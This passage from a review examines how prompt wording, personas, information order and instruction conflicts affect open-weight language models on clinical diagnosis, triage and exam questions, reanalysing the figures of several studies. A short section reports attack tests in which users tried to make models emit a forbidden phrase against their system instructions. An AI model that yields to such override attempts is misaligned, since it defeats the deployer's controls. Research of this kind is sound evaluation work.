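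| Imaging, physical, laboratory | 95.7 | 40.4 | 46.3 | 66.0 | 62.1 |

The supplement gives two conflicting sets of results for the standard order. The table uses the set that matches the averages and ranges in the main article.

The average over the four conditions moved by only about 3 points, because a gain on one condition often came with a loss on another. Llama 2 Chat recognised pancreatitis best when the laboratory results came last, and cholecystitis best when the imaging came last. Doctors rely heavily on blood levels of pancreatic enzymes to diagnose pancreatitis and on ultrasound to diagnose cholecystitis, so the model may have given extra weight to whatever it read last, much as GPT-3 favoured the labels near the end of its prompt in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The other two models showed this pattern less clearly.

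No order of the results was best for every condition, so a clinician would need to suspect the diagnosis already to choose the best one. A hospital can avoid variation between users by having its software always insert the results in the same order, but that order will still work better for some conditions than others.

Leaving information out had even larger effects. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy rose by 21.6 points on pancreatitis when it received only the history and laboratory results, and by 18.5 points on cholecystitis when it received only the history and radiology reports. The models were evidently poor at picking out the important findings in a full record, which may also be why the order mattered so much.

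### Broken formats and the comparison with doctors

In another part of the study, the models saw only the patient's history and had to request examinations and tests before making a diagnosis. They had to write each request in a fixed format so that software could read it. The models broke this format once every two to four patients, for example by writing "Perform a physical examination" instead of "Action: Physical Examination". They tried to use a tool that did not exist, such as a consultation with a specialist, once every two to five patients. They also made a format error when giving their diagnosis once every three to five patients.

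When given all the information at once, WizardLM followed the format reliably, but Llama 2 Chat broke it for almost every patient. For example, it might add an explanation when told to give only the diagnosis. The researchers wrote software that could interpret most of these replies, so the accuracy figures are higher than a simple parser would have produced.

Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the same patients, 20 with each condition. The three doctors from Germany, who were still in specialist training, averaged 87.5%, and a senior doctor from the United States reached 92.5%. The five models in this comparison, two of them medical, scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average. Most of the models matched the doctors on appendicitis but did much worse on cholecystitis and diverticulitis.

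This gap is larger than most of the changes from rewording. None of the wordings reported by Hager and colleagues would have brought these models up to the doctors' level across all four conditions.

### What the figures "8 to 50%" and "5 to 18%" refer to

Later papers sometimes summarise the study by Hager and colleagues with two misleading ranges: instructions changed performance by 8 to 50%, and the order of information changed it by 5 to 18%.

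The range of 8 to 50% that Hager and colleagues mention in their discussion comes from other fields, not from patient records. They cite *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), in which Yang, Wang and colleagues used language models to search for better instructions. The best instructions they found beat human-written ones by up to 8% on a set of school mathematics problems and by up to 50% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Both numbers are upper limits, one for each test set, so they do not form a range. They also measure the benefit of a deliberate search, and two clinicians who happen to word a request differently would not necessarily see such a gap.

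The range of 5 to 18% comes from the patients with abdominal pain. The differences of 5.4, 7.9 and 18.0 percentage points are the largest for three separate models, each on the condition where order mattered most for that model, so they describe the worst cases, not the usual effect. The largest change from rewording that Hager and colleagues report in the text is 16 points, which came from removing instructions altogether.

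### Newer models on real records

Accuracy on the abdominal pain cases has risen sharply since 2024. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, a study that Hager co-authored, gave newer models all the information for each patient at once. The open-weight models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 90.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 82.0% |

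These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 averages, which weight the four conditions equally. Schwethelm and colleagues appear to weight every patient equally, which raises the score because appendicitis is both the easiest condition and the most common. Weighted by patient, the three general models from 2024 would have scored about 66% to 75%. Even the new 2-billion-parameter model scores well above that, although the studies also differ in their prompts and scoring.

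Format errors also seem to be rarer, at least in the larger models. Schwethelm and colleagues built a new test with 10,000 patients and 19 conditions, in which the model again had to request examinations and tests. Gemma 4 31B made about 5.5 requests per patient, of which 0.56% were malformed, or about one for every 32 patients. Qwen3.6 35B made about one malformed request for every ten patients. Qwen3.5 2B still made about three for every four patients, and its accuracy was only 51.3%. A small model that does well when it receives the whole case may therefore do badly when it has to follow a procedure.

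Schwethelm and colleagues did not test different wordings of the same request, so the higher accuracy does not show that newer models are less sensitive to wording. Their experience with prompts for another task, extracting data from discharge summaries, suggests that instructions still matter. The closed Gemini models they used needed rules for ambiguous cases, but each added rule made them more likely to overthink simple cases.

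Two other studies did compare prompts on real records, and both found small effects. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of the same questions. Most models were about equally accurate with both, and neither wording was consistently better. The medical model MedGemma had no systematic advantage over general Gemma models of the same size.

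*The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* covers 12 open-weight models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama families. The researchers compared several prompting strategies, such as adding worked examples, and no strategy was best for every model. The differences between strategies were small overall but more noticeable in the smallest models (1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters). Qwen3-8B had the best result, a macro-F1 of 0.89, so a model that fits on modest hardware can do this task well.

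Finding a stated fact or symptom is easier than choosing between diagnoses, so there were probably fewer borderline answers that a new wording could change. Both studies also used prompts that researchers had prepared, while the gap of 0.6 AUROC in 2024 arose when a dozen clinicians wrote their own instructions.

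## Telling a small model to act as a physician

Prompts for medical use often begin by giving the model a role, such as "You are a senior physician", in the hope that it will answer like one. In Hariprasad's study, such personas did badly in some models, but the study's table contradicts its claim that they lowered accuracy in every model and on every set of questions. Hariprasad gives that claim as the reason developers of healthcare tools should avoid personas. In other studies, expert personas have usually made little difference to factual accuracy, with a few large losses and no dependable gain.

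### Five models and five prompts

Hariprasad drew 200 questions at random from each of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA and wrote each question in five prompt styles. Five models each answered the resulting 3,000 prompts at temperature 0, for a total of 15,000 replies.

Four of the five models were instruction-tuned: Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral 7B. The fifth, Meditron-7B, is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on medical papers and guidelines but no instruction tuning. The table gives the accuracy of the four instruction-tuned models in percent. "Physician" refers to the roleplay prompt style, and "direct" refers to the bare one.

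| Question set | Model | Original | Formal | Simplified | Physician | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Phi-3 Mini | 44.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 48.0 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| MedQA | Gemma 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| MedQA | Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| MedMCQA | Phi-3 Mini | 52.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 37.5 | 52.0 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3.2 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
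| MedMCQA | Gemma 2 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| MedMCQA | Mistral 7B | 44.5 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 44.0 |
| PubMedQA | Phi-3 Mini | 42.5 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 31.0 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3.2 | 59.5 | 51.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | Gemma 2 | 28.0 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 30.5 |
| PubMedQA | Mistral 7B | 39.5 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 45.5 |

The physician persona lowered accuracy most for Phi-3 Mini on MedQA, from 48.0% with the direct prompt to 26.5%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Mistral 7B lost 16.5 points on the same questions.

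Llama 3.2, however, had its best PubMedQA score (65.0%) with the persona. Overall, the persona tended to score lower than the direct prompt, doing so in eight of the twelve rows, but it scored higher in three and the same in one. It was the worst of the five styles in seven rows, compared with the two or three expected by chance. With 200 questions per set, a gap of a few points may also be due to chance, and Hariprasad tested the differences between models for statistical significance but not those between prompt styles.

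The largest difference in the table is between two prompts that don't use the physician persona. On PubMedQA, Phi-3 Mini scored 53.5% with the formal prompt and 31.0% with the direct one, a gap of 22.5 points. Hariprasad recommends direct prompts for small models, but in this case the direct prompt scored the lowest of the five.

In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Clinical Question Answering* (2026), the version submitted to a medical informatics journal, Hariprasad concludes more cautiously that roleplay prompts "may reduce reliability". Hariprasad still states in the abstract that these prompts lowered accuracy across all models and datasets.

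### The role or the form of the reply?

The formal style also gives the model a persona. Hariprasad's example of a formal MedQA prompt begins "You are a medical expert." On the two multiple-choice sets, the formal prompts scored on average 2.6 points below the original wording, while the physician prompts scored 7.8 points below it. Something other than the medical role may therefore have caused much of the physician prompts' drop.

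One possible explanation is how the prompt ends. In the printed examples, the other four styles all include an instruction to reply with only a letter. The physician prompt has no such instruction and ends with "Your answer (A, B, C, or D):". Phi-3 Mini and Gemma 2 both responded to it with "The correct answer is" before naming an option, but put the letter first when the prompt was formal. With Hariprasad's limit of 10 tokens, a slightly longer opening would have left no room for the letter.

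About 105 of Phi-3 Mini's 1,000 MedQA replies were invalid, and the model got 43 fewer questions right with the physician persona than with the direct prompt. By a rough calculation, the invalid replies would account for the whole loss if nearly all of them came from the physician prompt and the model would otherwise have got 48% of those questions right. Hariprasad remarks that Phi-3 Mini's invalid replies seemed to depend on the prompt style, but the table gives only one rate for all five styles together, so this explanation remains a guess.

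Hariprasad offers two other explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. A small model may struggle to play a character and reason about a question at the same time, or the persona may fit badly with the chat template the model learned in training.

### Consistent but wrong

To measure how stable the answers were, Hariprasad gave each question a consistency score. It is the number of prompt styles that produced the most common answer, divided by five. If the five answers are A, B, B, B and A, the most common is B:

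consistency = 3 / 5 = 0.60

A score of 1 means that the model gave the same answer every time, whether or not that answer was right.

Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three question sets, with average consistency scores of 0.845 to 0.888, but it was the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models. On MedQA, it gave the same answer under all five styles for 127 of the 200 questions, and 77 of those answers were wrong. One question described a woman whose chest pain woke her at night, a pattern typical of angina caused by coronary artery spasm. The right answer was a nitrate, but Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, under all five styles.

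Gemma 2's consistency did not predict its accuracy. When all five of its answers to a question matched, it was right on 50 of 127 questions (39%). When they differed, its most common answer was right on 30 of 73 (41%). A clinician who rephrased a question to check the model and got the same answer five times would have had no more reason to believe it than if the answers had varied.

Hariprasad suggests that Gemma 2 inherited its errors from the larger model whose outputs Google used to train it. A preference for certain option letters could also make its wrong answers consistent, since a model that answered D to every question would have a perfect consistency score.

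On PubMedQA, 99% of Meditron-7B's replies were invalid, and its reported consistency was 0.010. Hariprasad defines consistency as the share of five answers that match the most common one, so no score can fall below 0.2. Hariprasad also writes that invalid replies stayed in the calculation, but Meditron-7B would then have scored close to 1, because "invalid" would almost always have been its most common answer. The reported score makes sense if the software counted only valid replies as agreement, since 10 valid replies out of 1,000 give exactly 0.010.

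If the software did work this way, Meditron-7B could have scored at most 0.772 on MedQA, because 22.8% of its replies were invalid. It scored 0.761, so its valid answers hardly ever changed with the prompt. But its most common answer to each question was right only 30% of the time, not far above guessing. A model that gives the same letter to most questions would produce similar figures.

The same rule would also have lowered the score of Phi-3 Mini, the least consistent model on MedQA at 0.698. Some of its apparent sensitivity to wording would then be difficulty with the reply format. Meditron-7B's failures are weak evidence about medical models in general, because it has no instruction tuning and a hospital would not normally choose such a model to answer questions.

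### Expert personas and factual accuracy

Larger studies of personas have used general questions more often than medical ones. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions in eight subject areas, including medicine. A later revision covers open-weight models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role, most made no significant difference, and some lowered it.

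For each question, Zheng and colleagues could find roles that led to the right answer, but their methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. With 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question, a few will be correct by luck.

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models tested, the results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. But many of the personas described a person's gender or sexual orientation, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of a professional role.

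*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles more directly in nine open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The 27 tasks included a set of 818 health questions. A role such as "You are an expert in biology" helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. On average, narrow roles that another model wrote for each question produced small gains, while broad roles, which are closer to "You are a physician", had no significant effect.

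Irrelevant details did more damage. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the model a name or a favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure reflects the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it is larger than the typical drop, but a hospital that names its assistant should still test the prompt with that name in it. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes made the models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust but did not help the smaller ones.

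The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). They put a persona before MMLU questions and used option-token scoring. The table shows percent accuracy without a persona, with the persona they matched to each subject area, and averaged over all twelve personas they wrote.

| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average of all twelve |
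|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

Invalid outputs therefore cannot explain these losses, but the 22-point fall in Llama 3.1 8B is still hard to interpret. For the social sciences, the "matched" persona was just a helpful assistant, yet the model's accuracy dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. That persona is unlikely to have erased the model's knowledge, but it may have changed how the model would begin its reply, which can distort option-token scores, as in the tests on hospital records.

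The length of the persona also mattered. In one comparison by Hu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens and 66.3% with a long description. None of the personas they tested was a physician.

### More expert in style, less obedient in format

In open-ended answers, a persona has a clearer effect on style than on accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, a closed model, and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5. A generic expert role raised the depth rating from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity rating from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. When software chose the most suitable of 38 roles for each question, the average rating for medical answers rose slightly, from 4.39 to 4.46.

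Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found that giving models a role made them worse at following output requirements, a drawback that matters more for hospital software. They gave eight recent models the same tasks with and without a role, along with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or JSON output. The role reduced compliance by 17 to 30 points in every model. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest, lost 24.5 points even though a model judge rated its answers as more expert and somewhat more correct. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 30.1 points.

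These results make it more plausible that format explains Phi-3 Mini's poor MedQA score. They also suggest that if a model's replies go straight to other software, a hospital should not use a persona in the prompt until it has checked that the software can still read them.

### Emergency physicians and routine cases

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight medical models on a clinical decision instead of exam questions. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters and included MedGemma 27B. Each had to decide whether a patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) and from 201 descriptions of more routine complaints. The system prompt said "You are a" followed by a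 role, and everything else stayed the same.

Telling a model to act as an emergency physician or emergency nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points on the routine cases. Accuracy averaged over all cases rose modestly, so the overall score alone does not show either effect.

Both results could occur because the models choose "emergency" more often. Abdullahi and colleagues found that medical roles increased how often the models chose that option, by up to 21 percentage points. It is presumably almost always the right choice for a suspected stroke, so a model can become more accurate on those cases without getting better at distinguishing urgent cases from routine ones. The same shift sends more patients with minor complaints to an emergency department. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the hospital uses the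 model.

Reviewers might not notice the problem from reading the replies. In a separate test with patients' questions about safety, three clinicians preferred the answers written under a medical role in 77.5% of the comparisons where they were at least 50% confident. The clinicians co-authored the study and saw only cases on which three model judges had agreed. When they compared the reasoning behind triage decisions, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements.

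Abdullahi and colleagues also told the models to act as a "cautious" or "bold" emergency physician. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B, one of the medical models, chose "emergency" in 72% of cases when told to be cautious and 69% when told to be bold. The order was reversed in MedGemma 27B, at 85% for cautious and 87% for bold. A hospital that wants to miss fewer emergencies therefore can't rely on the word "cautious" and has to count how many patients each prompt sends to emergency care.

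## An instruction meant to stabilise answers in emergency cases

Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tested an instruction that asks for steady, evidence-based answers on three open-weight models running on one workstation. The instruction made the answers of Gemma 3 12B clearly steadier. The answers of DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss 20B varied about as much as before, and gpt-oss 20B produced more invalid outputs.

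### Six patients at three timepoints

Harada used six synthetic emergency cases, such as pneumonia that progresses towards sepsis and a blood clot in the lung that leads to shock. Each model received a case in three instalments within one conversation, so its earlier replies stayed in the prompt as the patient got worse. After each instalment, the model had to return JSON with a probability for each of ten diagnoses and each of eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or transferring the patient to intensive care. It also had to name its first-choice action in a separate field.

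Harada tested a neutral baseline prompt and 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, persona, urgency, risk tolerance and brevity. Each prompt was run under three instruction layers. BASE was the ordinary version, STABLE was an instruction to vary style less and rely more on the evidence, and WOBBLEv2 was an internal check for abrupt switches between ways of answering. Running everything three times gave each model 1,080 possible comparisons between a variant and the baseline under each layer.

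Some variants changed the meaning of the instructions. One told the model to avoid missing severe illness, and a doctor given the same advice might reasonably order more tests. Under STABLE, this variant had the largest effect at the last timepoint on both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Under WOBBLEv2, a politeness marker was the most disruptive variant for gpt-oss. These rankings are uncertain because each variant had at most 18 comparisons at the last timepoint.

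### The Jensen-Shannon distance

Harada measured changes with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which expresses how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Call the probabilities under the baseline p, those under the variant q, and the average of the two m. The calculation first measures how far p lies from m:

D(p, m) = sum over all options of p × log(p / m)

It does the same for q, averages the two results and takes the square root:

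distance = √[(D(p, m) + D(q, m)) / 2]

Two identical sets of probabilities have a distance of 0. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1, when the two sets have no option in common.

Suppose a model gives antibiotics 60% and intravenous fluids 40%, and a reworded prompt reverses these figures. The average m is 50% for each, so:

D(p, m) = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.029  
D(q, m) ≈ 0.029  
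distance = √0.029 ≈ 0.17

The first choice has changed even though the distance is small. A move from 90/10 to 60/40 has a larger distance, about 0.30, but leaves the first choice the same. A hospital therefore needs to know both the average distance and how often the first choice changes.

Harada's article does not state the base of the logarithm. The standard function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses natural logarithms by default. Natural logarithms would multiply every distance by about 0.83, turning the 0.17 in the example into 0.14, but would not change the comparisons between models and instructions.

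### Results with the stability instruction

The distances below are averages over all three timepoints. The last two columns refer to the final timepoint only.

| Model | Layer | Diagnosis distance | Action distance | Mean distance | First action changed | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | BASE | 0.253 | 0.359 | 0.306 | 47.1% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | STABLE | 0.248 | 0.357 | 0.303 | 53.3% | 19.3% |
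| Gemma 3 12B | BASE | 0.151 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 38.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | STABLE | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.126 | 25.3% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 20B | BASE | 0.157 | 0.328 | 0.243 | 58.4% | 26.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | STABLE | 0.148 | 0.319 | 0.234 | 52.9% | 39.9% |

STABLE cut Gemma 3's mean distance by 27%. The reductions for DeepSeek-R1 (0.003) and gpt-oss (0.009) are too small to mean much. WOBBLEv2, which was not meant to steady the answers, also lowered the mean distance in all three models, by up to 0.010.

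The result for gpt-oss is even less certain because Harada could compare two replies only if both were valid. Under STABLE, 489 of the 1,080 comparisons remained, against 758 under BASE. If the cases that produced broken JSON also had the least stable answers, excluding them would make the model look more stable than it was.

The invalid outputs may have come from the limit of 1,000 tokens per reply. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss write out their reasoning before they answer, which could have used up the limit before the JSON was complete. Gemma 3 does not do this and had no invalid outputs. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a hard mathematics test. The deployer can shorten the reasoning by adding a line such as "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt. Harada does not break down the invalid outputs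 by cause, so this explanation is untested.

Harada also ran DeepSeek-R1 outside its developer's recommended settings, using a system prompt and a temperature of 0.2. DeepSeek advises users of the R1 series to put all instructions in the user message instead of a system prompt, and to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. NVIDIA's *deepseek r1 0528*, a page about a later version of the full-size model, lists support for system prompts as a change, so the advice against them depends on the version.

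In Gemma 3's replies, the action named as first choice was often not the one given the highest probability. The two matched in about 87% of replies at the first timepoint, but by the last they matched in only 39% under BASE and 40% under STABLE. The JSON was always valid, but a hospital's software could show a different recommendation depending on which field it read. Harada recommends working out the first choice from the probabilities.

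### Why treatment choices moved more than diagnoses

Action probabilities moved more than diagnosis probabilities in every model, under every layer and at every timepoint. The gap averaged 0.107 and was largest for gpt-oss, at 0.171 under both BASE and STABLE. At the last timepoint, the first-choice action differed from the baseline's in 25% to 58% of comparisons.

Harada suggests that treatment choices have more dimensions than diagnoses and depend more on thresholds. Thresholds are the more plausible cause in this test. For example, two prompts can lead a model to the same diagnosis of pneumonia, but a hint of urgency in one of them can change its choice from a general ward to intensive care. The number of options cannot be the cause, because the models chose from ten diagnoses but only eight actions.

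The scoring may also have contributed. Harada's method scales the eight action probabilities to add up to 100%, but a patient in septic shock can need antibiotics, fluids, drugs to raise the blood pressure and intensive care all at once. A model that would rate several actions as necessary has to rank them, and a small shift can then change which comes first. In such a case, the doctor might carry out the same plan whichever action the model ranked first.

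The experiment did not measure correctness, and Harada says the results are not evidence of clinical error. A change from a bad first choice to a good one counts the same as the reverse. STABLE could also have made Gemma 3 more consistently wrong, as Gemma 2 often was in Hariprasad's experiment.

### How much of the change was chance?

Harada ran every prompt three times but does not report how much the baseline's replies differed between runs, so readers cannot compare the instruction's effect with random variation. Even at a temperature of 0.2, if the two leading options had scores of 2.0 and 1.9, their probabilities would be about 62% and 38%, and two runs of the same prompt would disagree 47% of the time.

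Such measurements can be unstable. In another experiment by Harada, language models played patients deciding whether to seek care, and the share of 24 prompt pairs that led to different actions ranged from 0% to 45.8% between runs.

The six cases also provide less evidence than 1,080 comparisons might suggest. At the last timepoint, each model had only 18 baseline replies per layer (six cases in three runs), and Harada compared each reply with 20 variants. A single unusual baseline reply could therefore produce 20 apparent changes.

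Without a noise floor, it is also harder to interpret how differences grow over a conversation. The mean distance was larger at the last timepoint than at the first for every model and layer. With BASE, Gemma 3's first action changed in 4.2% of comparisons at the first timepoint, 20.8% at the second and 38.9% at the third. The 4.2% figure means that neither wording nor chance had much effect on Gemma 3's first reply.

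Harada concludes that small differences in wording persist and grow as the conversation continues. Random differences would grow in the same way, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. The cases also became more complicated as the patients deteriorated, which could have brought more actions close to the threshold. The increase was not always steady. Under BASE, DeepSeek-R1's first action changed in 50.3% of comparisons at the first timepoint, 81.3% at the second and 47.1% at the third.

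### How strongly system prompts affect different models

An instruction like STABLE can help only if the model acts on it, and general research has found large differences between models. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 20 system prompts to 17 open-weight models and measured how much each prompt changed the calculations in the model's layers, the successive stages in which it processes text. On average, the prompts clearly altered 3.6% of the layers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 68.8% in OLMo 2 7B.

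The figure was 45.2% for Gemma 2 9B and 18.8% for Qwen 2.5 14B. DeepSeek built its R1 14B model on Qwen 2.5 14B, so this difference fits Harada's finding that STABLE affected Gemma 3 but not DeepSeek-R1. The match is only suggestive, because Usama and Chang tested neither of the model versions Harada used. Models with larger internal changes tended to change their written replies more, but a larger internal change does not mean that a model follows instructions better.

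The share of layers altered also depended on the type of instruction. Personas altered about half on average and format instructions 44.5%, but safety instructions altered only 7.3%, hardly more than a minimal prompt.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A hospital's system prompt might require a full list of warning signs while a hurried physician asks for one sentence. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested simple conflicts of this kind, such as a system prompt that asked for at least ten sentences and a user who asked for fewer than five. The table shows how often three open-weight models met a requirement when it was given alone, and how often they followed only the system prompt when the user contradicted it. The first column uses the short versions of the instructions, and the second averages over all versions of the test.

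| Model | Requirement alone | System prompt followed in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |

The models could follow the requirements, but placing one in the system prompt gave it little priority. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised Llama 70B's rate from 14.2% to 31.7% with the short instructions. The models also rarely pointed out the contradiction (0.1% of replies for Qwen and 20.3% for Llama 70B), so a physician would usually not learn that the model had dropped one of the instructions.

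Newer models do better, though not uniformly. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) also tested conflicting instructions. When Qwen3.5-27B could reason first, it followed the priority rule in 98.5% of the replies that settled on one side, and in 87.1% of all usable replies.

Reasoning seems to help in *IH-Benchmark* (2026) as well. In one group of tests, Gemma 4 31B scored 84.2 in what appears to be its reasoning mode and 63.5 without it. The closed model GPT 5.4 scored 93.7 with medium reasoning and 70.0 with none. If a hospital turns reasoning off to get faster replies, the model may therefore follow the hospital's system prompt less reliably.

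OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system instructions above the user's, but the smaller model does this less reliably. In tests where a user tried to make the model say a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-20b passed 63.9%, gpt-oss-120b 78.0% and the closed model o4-mini 91.7%. The tests used deliberate attacks rather than ordinary requests from physicians.

### Long prompts and long conversations

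Real system prompts often contain many rules. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements, based on the system prompts of 50 working applications. The best-performing model, the open-weight QwQ-32B, met every requirement in 27.2% of the instructions, compared with 19.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.5% for Mistral 7B.

Rules that apply only under certain conditions were especially hard to follow. Qwen3-32B met 57.5% of plainly stated requirements but 41.1% of conditional ones. Clinical instructions are often conditional, such as "If the patient is pregnant, do not suggest this drug." *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating an instruction at the end of a long prompt often restores compliance to 90% or more.

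Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B, followed requirements over 50 exchanges. Compliance with a single requirement fell by 26% on average between the first and last exchange. With three requirements from the start, it fell by 38%, and when the user added them one at a time, it fell by 63%.

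Some of this loss could have occurred because the software dropped the oldest text when a conversation became too long for the model. But compliance still fell by 27% in a version where every active requirement had appeared within the previous 15 exchanges. The requirements were in the user's messages, so the decline might differ for a system prompt, which the software normally resends with every request.

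The decline may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports experiments in which models' drift from their original instructions levelled off and reminders reduced it.

The content of a user's messages can reduce accuracy more than the length of the conversation does. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), the user suggested a wrong answer to a medical question at each step. Llama 3 70B scored 17 points lower on both MedQA and MedMCQA than when it answered the whole question at once. Qwen 3 32B lost 40 to 60 points across the question sets and did worse than random guessing.

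## Exam questions for MedGemma: step-by-step reasoning, examples and the order of the options

Prompt writers are often advised to ask the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) and to include worked examples. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) reported in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* that both lowered the accuracy of MedGemma 4B, Google's small open-weight medical model. The model also changed 59.1% of its answers when the options came in a different order.

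These results should be treated with caution. The test stopped the model's reasoning after 256 tokens, and MedGemma 4B scored much higher in two other studies that used step-by-step prompts. The figures for reordering the options also conflict with those from another experiment in the same paper.

### Five prompts for the same questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan gave the model 4,183 MedMCQA questions at temperature 0. The direct prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, and the bare prompt contained only the question and its options.

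| Prompt | Accuracy | Answered A | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 47.6% | 45.9% | 0.07 |
| Bare | 43.0% | 41.2% | 0.05 |
| Step by step | 41.9% | 52.3% | 0.10 |
| Three examples, step by step | 40.8% | 68.4% | 0.18 |
| Three examples, direct | 35.7% | 76.0% | 0.22 |

Position bias compares how often the model gave each letter with how often that letter was correct. With the direct prompt, the model answered A 13.7 percentage points too often, and B, C and D 3.0, 3.6 and 7.1 points too rarely. The bias is the average of the four differences:

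bias = (0.137 + 0.030 + 0.036 + 0.071) / 4 ≈ 0.07

The last column of the table shows the bias calculated with this formula from the published answer counts. The paper's own bias values rank the prompts in the same order but are two to three times as high, at 0.137 for the direct prompt and 0.472 for direct answers with examples. The formula cannot produce 0.472 on these questions, because even a model that always chose the letter that is least often correct would score only 0.39.

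A model that always answered A would get 32.2% of the questions right. With three examples and a direct prompt, MedGemma scored only 3.5 points higher.

The three examples may have pushed the model towards A, as examples pushed GPT-3 towards certain labels in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The MedGemma paper does not print the examples. It describes five further conditions, including examples with balanced answer letters and examples in other orders, but gives no results for them. The loss may therefore be due to these three examples and not to worked examples in general.

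*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 open-weight models with and without five examples. The two sets of accuracies had a correlation of 0.991, so examples can't have hurt a few of these models far more than the rest. The correlation doesn't rule out an equal loss of accuracy in every model.

### Reasoning cut off after 256 tokens

Step-by-step prompting may have caused the 5.7-point loss because the model ran out of tokens before it reached the right option. Sadanandan and Behzadan say instead that the model considers the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one, but their first example fits the simpler explanation. A six-month-old child has a thick white patch inside the cheek, and the right answer is option D, candidiasis (a yeast infection). The model answered D when asked directly, but when asked to reason, it began with "A) Tuberculosis", noted that this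 was rare in children, went on to option B and ran out of tokens. The test recorded its answer as A.

The parser took the first valid letter in each reply. A reply that works through the options in order starts with A, so if the limit cuts it off, the parser is likely to count it as A. This would help explain why the share of A answers rose from 45.9% to 52.3%. In two other printed examples, about gout and the longest cranial nerve, the recorded answer was again A, the option the model discussed first. The paper shortens both replies, so readers can't see whether the model wrote a final answer.

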